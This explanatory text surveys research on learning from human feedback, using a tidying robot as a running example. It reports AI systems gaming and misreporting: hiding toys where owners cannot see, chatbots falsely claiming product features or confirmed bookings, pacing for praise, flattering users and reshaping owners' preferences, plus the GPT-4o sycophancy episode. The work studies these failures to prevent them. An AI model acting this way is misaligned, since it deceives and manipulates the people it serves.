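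Asking the robot would take less effort. Lang and colleagues suggest that a person who could question a system about the parts of its work that matter would be closer to seeing everything. They add that getting a system to reveal what it knows is an unsolved problem. Fable 5.1's denials about the office are an example of this problem. An owner can use the robot's answers to check its work only if there is another way to check those answers.

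### Modelling what the owner saw

If the manufacturer can't widen the owner's view, it can try to correct for what the owner doesn't see. Standard RLHF misinterprets ratings because it treats them as if the owner saw everything. Lang and colleagues examine the case where the software instead has accurate information about what the owner saw and would conclude from it. The software can then search for true values that would explain the ratings.

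In the living room, let x be the value of toys put away and y the value of toys under the sofa. The manufacturer knows that the owner trusts a clear floor with probability 0.8 and rates it at 7.6, so

0.8x + 0.2y = 7.6.

The correct answer, x = 10 and y = −2, satisfies this equation, but so does x = 7 and y = 10, and a robot trained on those second values would prefer hiding toys to putting them away. The owner would give the same ratings in either case, so no learning method can determine which values are correct without further information. Lang and colleagues call what the ratings leave undetermined the ambiguity. They prove that even perfect knowledge of the owner's beliefs and unlimited ratings determine the true return only up to this ambiguity and a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

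Ratings from evenings when the owner is less sure of the floor can sometimes remove the ambiguity. Suppose that on some evenings the sofa stands slightly out of place, which lowers the owner's confidence that the floor is clear to 0.5, and the owner rates those evenings at 4. If the sofa's position does not change the value of either outcome, these ratings give a second equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = 4, and the only solution to the two equations is x = 10 and y = −2. The manufacturer has then worked out that the owner dislikes toys under the sofa, although the owner has never knowingly rated a room with toys there.

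Lang and colleagues tested the method on their software assistant in four settings, using simulated people whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while the corrected version found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain. In the setting where the method failed, the assistant still hid error messages, as it had under standard RLHF.

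Owners' beliefs are harder to obtain outside an experiment. They differ between owners, change when an owner finds a toy train behind a cushion, and are seldom as definite as "0.8". People don't form beliefs about the position of every object in a room, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only their expectations about the features they care about, such as whether the toys are where they belong.

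Rough estimates may be good enough where no ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values. For example, if the manufacturer already knows that hidden toys are worth −2 and assumes a trust of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.7, it will infer that proper tidying is worth 8.5 instead of 10 but still rank the outcomes correctly. Where ambiguity remains, the correction can backfire. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some values consistent with all the feedback lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would produce.

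### Rating after the consequences are known

An owner who can't see under the sofa when rating the robot may find out what is there by the weekend, so a manufacturer could ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this idea in *RLHS* with chatbots that give shopping advice. They found that training on ratings given before the consequences can produce very different behaviour from training on ratings given after them.

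In Liang and colleagues' main setting, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of three products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing. Liang and colleagues score the true utility as 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid, so the highest possible score is 1.

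During the chatbot's training, a larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. When it judged them as soon as they ended, the chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot assured the customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, although none did. Liang and colleagues found the same divergence with chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses.

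The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates what happens after the purchase, for instance that the television arrives and lacks 8K resolution, and the simulated customer rates the conversation knowing the outcome. With this training, true utility rose along with satisfaction, and the chatbot told the customer that no television met the requirement.

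Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online, 20 for each of ten shopping scenarios. Half used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used the one trained on hindsight ratings. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could return what they had bought, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

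| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one, and might have shipped the other because it scored 0.05 points higher. For the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, higher early satisfaction went with higher true utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, so those ratings were no longer a reliable measure of its advice once they had become its training target.

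Liang and colleagues argue that a rating can be based on a simulated future even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as it is independent of what the chatbot told the customer. If the simulation draws on the actual product table and ignores the chatbot's claims, a false claim about 8K resolution can't make the simulated television any better. Errors in the simulation may make training less accurate, but exaggerating still won't raise the chatbot's rating.

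That independence is harder to arrange for a robot, because its work changes the room, and the simulation must start from where the toys really are. In a simulated home, the software has this information and could simulate the week up to the moment when a child asks for the train. In a real home, a simulation that starts from the evening photograph leaves out whatever the owner can't see. It would predict a pleasant week in a tidy room, and the robot would get a high rating for putting the toys under the sofa.

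The manufacturer could instead delay the rating until the household has lived with the results. In the worked example, the earlier calculation for inspections also applies to a week of ordinary life. If q is the probability that the household learns where the toys are before giving its rating, honest tidying scores higher once q exceeds 0.35. A family with small children would easily exceed that threshold for toys, but letters in the wrong drawer may go unnoticed until somebody needs them, perhaps months later.

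Waiting also has drawbacks. Training gets its results a week late, possibly from a version of the software that the robot no longer runs. By then other people have used the room, and an owner who finds the train under the sofa may not know whether the robot or a child put it there. The participants in Liang and colleagues' study had a much easier task, because they learned at once whether one product had one feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

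A robot may also be able to raise a later rating by changing the owner's mood or wishes instead of the room. Some acts leave no evidence for the owner to find, and an owner who never learns that the robot went into a private office will give it the same rating after a year as on the first evening.

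## The owner's reactions as a reward

An owner who is at home while the robot tidies judges it as it works. They say "good" when it picks up a toy, frown when it reaches for the jigsaw and smile at a clear rug. A manufacturer can count each reaction as a small reward, which gives the robot far more feedback to train on than a single daily star rating. However, the total reward can grow without the room getting any tidier. A robot can keep repeating the steps that earn praise and never finish the job, or it can change the owner so that they give praise more easily.

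### Praise for every step

Suppose the robot is holding the toy train three steps from the basket, and the third step ends with the train inside. The owner says "good" after every step towards the basket, which counts as 1 point, and says nothing when the robot steps back. Learning algorithms usually discount later rewards, which means multiplying them by a number below 1 for every step of delay. With a discount of 0.95, going straight to the basket earns

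1 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 2.85.

The praise then stops, because the train is put away. If the robot instead steps forward, back and forward again, it earns a point on every second step. Doing so for ever earns

1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3.

Training on praise therefore favours a robot that paces in front of the basket with the train in its gripper. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. The owner's praise would seem normal to another person, since every "good" followed a step in the right direction.

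A deadline reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the robot has nine steps and rewards aren't discounted, it can waste six steps pacing, still finish on time, and collect six points instead of three.

The owner could stop the pacing by changing the size of the rewards. When the robot is one step from the basket, finishing earns 1 point and pacing earns about 9.7, so the last "good" would have to be worth nearly ten ordinary ones. Scolding the robot for each step back would also work, if each scolding subtracted more than about 0.85 points.

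### How people praise a learner

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people make such adjustments by asking them to train virtual dogs. Each dog started in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach a house in the top right corner. It was supposed to go up the left side and along the top, staying out of a four-tile garden. After each step, the trainer chose a response on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

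| Experiment | People | What the learner did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs took one step each | 36 people's feedback contained a positive reward cycle |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 71 people's feedback contained one |
| 2a | 37 | One dog improved on a fixed schedule over 8 days | A test loop on the last day still earned 0.67 on average |
| 2b | 41 | The same, but with seven perfect days before the test loop | The loop earned 0.19, not clearly above zero |
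| 3a, 3b, 3c | 180 each | Dogs or a child learned from the feedback as it came | Learners that maximised reward exploited the cycles |

The count in the first experiment was cautious. Ho and colleagues also asked the trainers which sequences of scolding and praise a dog would find worthwhile, and used those answers to decide whether a loop through the garden counted. So 36 of 39 people set up a loop that, by their own account, a dog would find worthwhile. Sixteen of them made things worse by rewarding any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could collect praise by walking up and down.

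The second set of experiments tested whether people reduce their praise once a dog knows the task. People did reduce it, but slowly. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on experiment 2a, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found that 24 of 37 people's responses to the test loop still added up to a gain. After seven perfect days, praise for the intermediate steps still averaged 0.43, well above zero, although by then people punished enough of the loop to cancel most of the gain.

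In the third set, the learner could exploit its trainer. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated each response as a sign of whether the last step was right. All learned to stay on the path. Those that treated responses as signs also went into the house, while the reward maximisers often turned back for more praise. Ho and colleagues found no evidence that people reduced their praise when this happened, and in two of the three experiments people gave slightly more praise to some of the learners that were exploiting them.

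A simulated trainer successfully taught the task to every type of learner by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing walking backwards or entering the garden. People did not teach this way, and they generally had more trouble training the learners that were better at maximising reward.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell the learner which action is right, and expect it to be understood that way. "Good" means "yes, that way", so the learner gets no new information from hearing it twice for the same step. The slow decline in praise fits the incentive theory a little better, since a trainer who uses praise as an incentive would also wean the dog off treats. But such a trainer would have reacted to a dog that kept turning back at the door.

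The participants knew that the dogs and the child were virtual, so an owner might treat a real robot differently. Still, Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles by mistake.

### Reading praise as evidence

If owners use praise as a message, the robot's software can read it as one. It starts with several guesses about what the owner wants and revises them after each reaction by Bayes' rule:

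P(policy | reactions) ∝ P(reactions | policy) × P(policy).

For example, the robot may give equal probability to toys belonging in the basket by the door and in the chest by the window. It takes a step towards the basket and the owner says "good". If owners say "good" after 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones, the basket's probability rises to 90%, and after another "good" to about 99%. Further praise hardly changes the probability. Pacing brings no benefit, because the robot's objective is now to do what the owner wants, and praise only helps it work out what that is.

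Praise carries little information, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes evaluative feedback, which judges an action, from corrective feedback, which also indicates what the right action would have been.

A later experiment, which shares two authors with the dog studies, complicates the case for this repair. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to head for the door from every tile, but it started next to the door, so the trainer had to encourage it to walk away before teaching it to come back. Each dog had 40 steps in which to learn this, and an ideal trainer would have needed 11 on average.

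| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with a preview of the feedback's effect | Without a preview |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, discount 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maximises reward, discount 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Maximises reward, discount 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Maximises reward, discount 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Reads feedback as a signal, adds it up | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Reads feedback as a signal, averages it | 26.7% | 26.3% |

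People did best with a learner that ignored future reward, and the two learners that treated feedback as a signal did little better than the most far-sighted reward maximiser. A likely reason is that trainers had to praise steps away from the door and later undo the effect of that praise. If a trainer praises a step three times and then scolds it once, the running total is still 2 and the average 0.5, so both signal-based learners keep taking the step. The reward maximisers in this study gave the newest reaction a weight of 0.9. For the one that ignored future reward (a discount of 0), a single scolding therefore lowers the step's value from about 1 to −0.8.

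Treating the owner's praise as evidence of what they want works if the praise refers to the finished job. An owner who says "good" when the robot backs away from a cat sleeping on the sofa does not mean that the robot should always back away from the sofa.

### Acting only on the next reaction

The short-sighted learner that people found easiest to train resembles TAMER, an older method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes TAMER as a way for a machine to learn from human reward alone by modeling that reward. The software learns to predict how the trainer will react to each possible action and takes the action with the best predicted reaction, without adding up the reactions that might follow later.

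This removes the cycle in front of the basket. At every point the robot predicts a "good" for stepping forward and silence for stepping back, so it steps forward until the train is in the basket. The robot does not have to ignore the future completely in this example, since any discount factor below about 0.62 would make finishing worth more than pacing.

However, a robot that considers only the next reaction can't plan for praise that comes after an unpraised step. If a chair blocks the way to the train, the robot has no reason to move it until the owner praises that too. Ho and colleagues object more generally that short-sightedness prevents useful generalisation to future actions. The method also relies on the owner staying silent when the robot goes backwards. With an owner like the sixteen who rewarded every step onto the path, the predicted praise is the same in both directions, so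 even a short-sighted robot may wander back and forth.

### Paying for differences

A manufacturer that wants the robot to plan ahead can reward changes in a potential Φ, as with the mug on its way to the sink. Here Φ can count the steps completed towards the basket, from 0 at the start to 3 when the train is inside, so a step forward adds 1 to the reward and a step back subtracts 1. Without discounting, the rewards around any loop add up to zero. The owner's spontaneous praise does not cancel out in this way because it rewards a step forward but does not penalize a step back.

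With a discount of 0.95, the software gives a reward of 0.95 × Φ(next) − Φ(now) instead. The discounted rewards add up to 0.95ᵀ × Φ(end) − Φ(start) after T steps. The robot gets 2.57 for going straight to the basket and 2.32 for pacing once before finishing, so delay lowers its reward.

The owner does not have to learn to praise in this pattern, because the software can calculate the rewards. But somebody has to supply Φ, the function that scores how close the robot is to the goal. Distance to a basket is easy to measure, but measuring progress towards a room that the owner is glad to come home to requires knowing what the owner wants, which is the original problem. If the manufacturer estimates Φ from the owner's praise, the robot can no longer gain reward by going round in circles, but it may still work towards a state that the owner praised by mistake.

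### Reactions depend on the owner's attention

All three repairs treat a reaction as mainly about the robot's last action, but it also depends on whether the owner is watching. Li and colleagues report that in several studies with TAMER, people gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. They also describe a study in which Knox and others programmed the learner to perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers responded with more feedback. The researchers built in this behavior, but a robot whose reward is the amount of praise it receives can get more by doing worse now and then.

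Using smiles as the reward would solve part of the problem, because the owner wouldn't have to remember to press a button. To test the idea, Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, train a character in a Mario game using only key presses while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers later built a model that predicted the key presses from the faces, and showed in simulation that a character could learn from those predictions alone.

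The model was more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would count, because these visitors exaggerated their expressions. An owner who knows that the robot learns from smiles may likewise start to smile on purpose. This makes the signal clearer, but it also makes smiling a deliberate input, like pressing a feedback button. If the owner doesn't know, some of their smiles will be unrelated to the robot, such as smiles at the cat or a message on their phone.

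### Changing what the owner wants

Even a robot that reads every reaction correctly and never paces can increase its reward by making the owner easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. The usual model scores every action with one reward function R, but in the extended model the score also depends on the person's state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the room. The same evening's work can therefore have several scores, and the model does not determine which should count.

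For example, an owner may have strict or relaxed standards. The owner starts out strict. If the robot spends an evening persuading them that clutter is cosy and that they deserve a rest, they are relaxed the next day. If the robot stops, they become strict again. The owner would rate an evening as follows.

| What the robot does | Strict owner | Relaxed owner |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies the room | 3 | 2 |
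| Talks the owner round and leaves the mess | 1 | 5 |
| Stays switched off | 2 | 4 |

The obvious objective is the total number of stars the owner gives over all evenings, which is the sum of R_θₜ, where θₜ is the owner's state of mind on evening t. A week of tidying earns 7 × 3 = 21 stars. A week of talking earns 1 star on the first evening and 5 on each of the other six, for a total of 31. The two policies tie over two evenings, and talking earns more stars over three or more.

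Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple settings with two states of mind, a robot that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change if the average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it.

The natural reply is to choose more carefully whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, which would have these effects in the living room:

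| Whose standards count | What the robot does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's on each evening | Talks the owner round | Rewards changes that make later evenings easier to please |
| The owner's at the end | Talks the owner round | Earlier standards never count |
| The owner's at the start | Tidies | Can hold the owner to standards they would have outgrown |
| Those the owner would have had without the robot | Tidies | Gives no credit for helping the owner to better standards |
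| Each evening's, with no influence allowed | Tidies | Often leaves the robot with almost nothing it may do |
| Tonight's only | Tidies | Permits influence that pays off within the evening |
| One standard that somebody declares correct | Depends on the standard | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version of the owner must do at least as well as with the robot off | Stays off | Often permits only inaction |

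Judging by the owner's final standards is the most permissive rule, because the robot can gain by persuading the owner to change those standards even when only one evening is left. Carroll and colleagues place standard training on human comparisons closest to this rule, since people judge a piece of work after it has affected them. Waiting a week before asking for a rating helps an owner who lacked the facts, but it also gives the robot a week to influence the owner.

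Judging by the initial standards seems safest and produces the right behaviour in the table, but it depends on which preferences the manufacturer happened to record. If the owner was relaxed about mess that day, the robot would persuade them every evening to accept it, and would do so again whenever they began to mind. The rule can even push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which an assistant encourages a man to become a poet because that is his greatest ambition, and he then hates the life.

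A short time horizon, the remedy for reward cycles, can also limit the robot's incentive to influence its owner. A robot that considers only tonight's rating has no reason to run a campaign that takes a week to raise ratings. But it also ignores the later harm from influence that works immediately, as when a website shows clickbait that gets a click today but loses the reader's trust over the following month. Complimenting the owner just before they rate the room could likewise raise tonight's rating and do harm later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

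A better formula can't settle the matter either, because the numbers do not determine whether the influence is bad. Suppose the strict owner lies awake worrying about crumbs, and a friend would also tell them to relax. The numbers in the table stay the same, but persuading the owner to be less strict now looks like a kindness. Any rule contains a judgement about which changes to a person are legitimate, even if its designer didn't notice making one. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

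### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval produces this kind of behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, politics and advice on risky choices.

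Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence, and to agree with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told the user the booking had gone through. When giving advice, it left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice, because simulated users who made that choice enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings afterwards.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so a further experiment repeated the emotional-support setting with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it was not told that these users were gullible.

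A manufacturer would have trouble noticing from average ratings that its robots had learned to flatter a few owners. Suppose 2 owners in 100 raise their ratings from 3 stars to 5 because of the flattery, and the other 98 don't change theirs. The average rises by 0.04 stars, which looks like a slight improvement. Inspecting 20 homes at random would miss every affected household about two times in three, and the manufacturer would have to inspect 149 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one.

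Standard tests did not detect the problem either. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. When a model wrote out its reasoning first, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as for the user's own good.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harm in the emotional-support setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot seemed safer than it was. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned a subtler trick, talking users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York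 in such weather.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The 2% result makes this less serious, because the problem could arise even if only a few real people rewarded bad behaviour. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

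They also point out why users are easier to exploit than paid raters. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. It does have information about its user. A household robot has far more, because it is there when the owner comes home tired, argues with a relative or has a drink.

### A flattering update

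OpenAI ran into the problem with real ChatGPT users in April 2025. It had released an update to its GPT-4o model to everyone by 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

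The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed several things besides the reward, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says only that the ratings likely played a role. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

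Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test measured flattery specifically, so the company had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good metrics, and it chose to release the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let problems of this kind block a release even when the metrics look good.

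A robot manufacturer comparing two versions of its software by star ratings would face the same choice. Test users' approval could not have settled it, because they approved of the very thing that was wrong.

### From chatbots to robots

These findings about flattery and influence come from text assistants, and the effect may be larger or smaller in a household robot. A robot can also win approval by apologising, tilting its head, using the owner's name or making a show of how hard it is working. Training on ratings would reinforce any of these behaviours that raised the score, just as it reinforces a false claim that a booking is confirmed.

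A robot rewarded by its owner's ratings could learn to apologise for failures instead of tidying better. Suppose it succeeds on half of its evenings, and the owner gives 4 stars for a success and 2 for a failure, an average of 3. A charming apology raises the rating of a failure to 3, and the average to 3.5. To gain the same half star by tidying better, the robot would have to succeed on 75% of evenings, which is much harder to learn than an apology. Once it has learned to apologise, its incentive to improve is halved, because each further success adds only one star instead of two.

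An apology such as "I couldn't reach the train behind the sofa" gives the owner a fact they can use, and a manufacturer would want to keep it. To check whether other apologies only win the owner over, the manufacturer could ask people who have never used the robot to rate the same rooms. If owners give 3.5 on average and the outsiders give 3, the robot's charm may explain part of the difference, but so may the owners' knowledge of which mess they don't mind. The manufacturer should therefore look at whether the gap grows from one software version to the next.

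## Learning from corrections, comparisons and questions

Suppose the owner sees the robot reaching for the jigsaw and pushes its arm aside. Under the usual control methods, the arm yields and then returns to its planned motion once the owner lets go, so the jigsaw still ends up in its box. A robot that learns from the push treats it as evidence that its objective is wrong, so it changes the objective and replans the rest of the job. It may then also leave alone some half-finished knitting on the armchair, which the owner has not mentioned.

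Corrections, comparisons and answers to questions can all work this way, as can praise when the software reads it as evidence.

### From an answer to a new objective

To learn from a choice, the software needs a model of how people choose. The standard one, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, puts a number on how much more reliably people choose as the gap in value grows. If r(A) and r(B) are the values of two ways of doing a job, then

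P(owner picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability is 0.5 when the two are equally good, 0.73 when A is better by 1, and 0.88 when A is better by 2.

Suppose A leaves the jigsaw on its tray and B puts it in its box. The robot is considering two guesses about the owner. Under "leave projects", the owner wants unfinished things left alone and values A at 2 more than B, so they pick A with probability 0.88. Under "clear surfaces", they value A at 1 less than B and pick it with probability 0.27. The guesses start out equally likely, and the owner picks A. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "leave projects" becomes

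(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

A second answer like it raises the probability to about 0.91.

An answer about the jigsaw changes the robot's objective, so it can also change what the robot does with the knitting. Suppose leaving the knitting out is worth 1 more than clearing it away under "leave projects", and 2 less under "clear surfaces". When the two guesses are equally likely, leaving it has an expected advantage of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the robot clears it away. After one answer about the jigsaw, the probability of "leave projects" is 0.77. The expected advantage is then 0.77 × 1 − 0.23 × 2 ≈ 0.3, so the robot leaves the knitting out.

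A robot can't list every objective an owner might have. Most systems therefore describe behaviour by a few features, such as the number of toys on the floor or the distance between the arm and anything fragile, and give each feature a weight. The value of the behaviour is the weighted sum of its features, so learning what the owner wants means finding the weights.

### Comparing two recordings

Comparisons require the least skill from the owner, who watches two clips and picks the better one. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) reports that people find it difficult to rate robot behaviour consistently on an absolute scale, so researchers have shown them pairs instead.

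The drawback is that each answer reveals little. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) notes that a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. The living room contains seventeen things, so a robot that had to learn separately whether to move each one would need at least seventeen answers, even if every answer were perfectly reliable. Features reduce that number, because one answer about unfinished projects covers both the jigsaw and the knitting.

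Answers also become less reliable when the two options are nearly equal. Wilde and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a slider that lets the person show how strongly they prefer one clip. In simulations and two user studies, including one where a robot served drinks, the robot learned better from the slider than from plain choices. One owner's "strongly prefer" may be another's "slightly", so the software also has to estimate how each person uses the scale.

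### Pushing the arm

A push contains more information than a choice, because it shows where the robot went wrong and in which direction to change. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues published a method for learning from pushes in 2017, and Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give a fuller account. When a person pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path smoothly towards the push and treats the bent path as the one the person would prefer. It then updates the weights:

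new weights = old weights + step size × (features of bent path − features of planned path).

Suppose the robot is carrying the mug over the jigsaw. Its planned path scores 0.8 on "closeness to unfinished projects", and the bent path scores 0.3. With a step size of 1, the weight on closeness falls by 0.5. The robot replans with the new weights while still carrying the mug, and also keeps further away from the knitting.

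But pushes are imprecise. If the owner's push also tilts the mug, the same formula raises the weight on tilting, and the robot wrongly learns that the owner likes tilted mugs. Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. With this rule, a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their body by accident had to correct the robot for an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every weight. In a study with real people, the rule did better when participants had to correct two features. When they had to correct only the cup's distance from the table, updating every weight gave a more accurate estimate of how much that distance mattered.

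An earlier user study compared learning from pushes with the usual approach of yielding and then resuming the plan. Ten people taught an arm to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table and steer it away from a laptop. When the robot learned, they spent less time pushing, used less force, and rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.10 out of 7, compared with 1.70 when it did not learn. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, though, and one participant thought a hard enough push switched it into another mode.

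The study is good evidence that people can convey an objective by pushing a robot. But the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them in advance the motion to teach, so the study did not test whether a robot can discover what people want in their own homes. Pushing also requires the owner to be in the room and react in time, so an owner who is at work while the robot tidies can't correct it this way.

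### Suggesting something slightly better

An owner may know that a motion is bad without knowing the best one. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) ask the person only for a slightly better motion. The person can pick one from a ranked list on a touch screen, move the arm by hand at one point along its path, or drag that point on a computer screen. For example, if the robot plans to lift a carton of eggs high above the table, the person can pick a path that stays near the surface. The software then updates its weights by the same rule as for a push.

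Jain and colleagues prove that such suggestions are enough. If each one closes, on average, a fraction α of the gap in value between the robot's motion and the best one, the robot's average shortfall over T rounds has an upper limit proportional to 1/(α√T). Four times as many suggestions halve this limit. The limit is five times as high for an owner who closes a tenth of the gap each time as for one who closes half, but it still shrinks with more rounds. If the owner's suggestions keep falling short of α, the limit includes an extra term that more training does not remove. The proof also assumes that the robot's features can express what the owner values.

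In the user study, five people trained a robot for a grocery checkout and two trained one for household tasks. For each task, they needed to choose from the list about three times and correct the path about twice. Training took 5.5 minutes per task at the checkout, and the researchers did not time the household tasks. At the checkout rate, training a robot for forty household chores would take almost four hours, although a robot that had trained on similar tasks performed better at the start of a new one.

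After about five rounds of feedback, the motions were better than those from a system trained on an expert's ratings. Two checkout users gave that system low scores, possibly because their preferences differed from the expert's. This is a reason to learn from the person who lives with the robot, but seven users are too few to show how much owners differ.

### Saying what is wrong

Speaking takes less effort than moving the robot's arm, and it lets the owner say how far a correction applies. Pushing the arm away from a jigsaw could mean "not that tray" or "not so fast", whereas the spoken instruction "never touch anything I'm in the middle of" covers both the jigsaw and any unfinished knitting.

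Robots are getting better at acting on such sentences. *π0.7* (2026), a post from Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot models, describes a model that follows new language commands and combines skills from different tasks to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with ‘Untrained’ Skills* quotes the company as saying the model can work out how to use an appliance when a person coaches it in words.

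A robot can obey a spoken correction without changing its objective. It may leave today's jigsaw alone when told to and still box next month's. To generalise, the software must store the correction and estimate how likely the owner would have been to say it under each guess about what they want. Someone who cares only about this jigsaw and someone who cares about every unfinished project are about equally likely to say "Leave that alone", so the robot would have to ask how widely the instruction applies.

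### Choosing what to ask

A robot that asks questions at random wastes the owner's time. It can choose better by asking the question with the largest expected information gain, which is its current uncertainty about the owner minus its average uncertainty after the answer. Wilde and colleagues use this measure to choose pairs of motions for people to compare. The table applies the measure to the two guesses about the jigsaw's owner, when both are equally likely.

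| Question | Chance of the first option under "leave projects" | Chance under "clear surfaces" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the jigsaw out, or box it? | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.30 bits |
| Put the toys in the basket, or leave them on the floor? | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 bits |
| Keep the tray where it is, or move it slightly? | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.01 bits |

The robot learns nothing by asking about the toys, because both guesses predict the same answer, and almost nothing by asking about the tray, because the owner hardly cares.

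Owners also learn about the robot from its questions. Habibian and colleagues describe a method that picks two clips that agree on what the robot has learned and differ on what it has not. If both clips show toys going into the basket but only one shows the jigsaw going into its box, the owner can see that the robot is unsure where the jigsaw goes.

A robot can also choose the form of its question. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes software that learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The software groups similar situations and asks more questions in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then decides whether to request approval of an action, a ranking of two actions, a correction, a demonstration or another form of feedback. The choice depends on the effort each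 form requires, how likely the person is to reply and what the robot has learned from each form so far.

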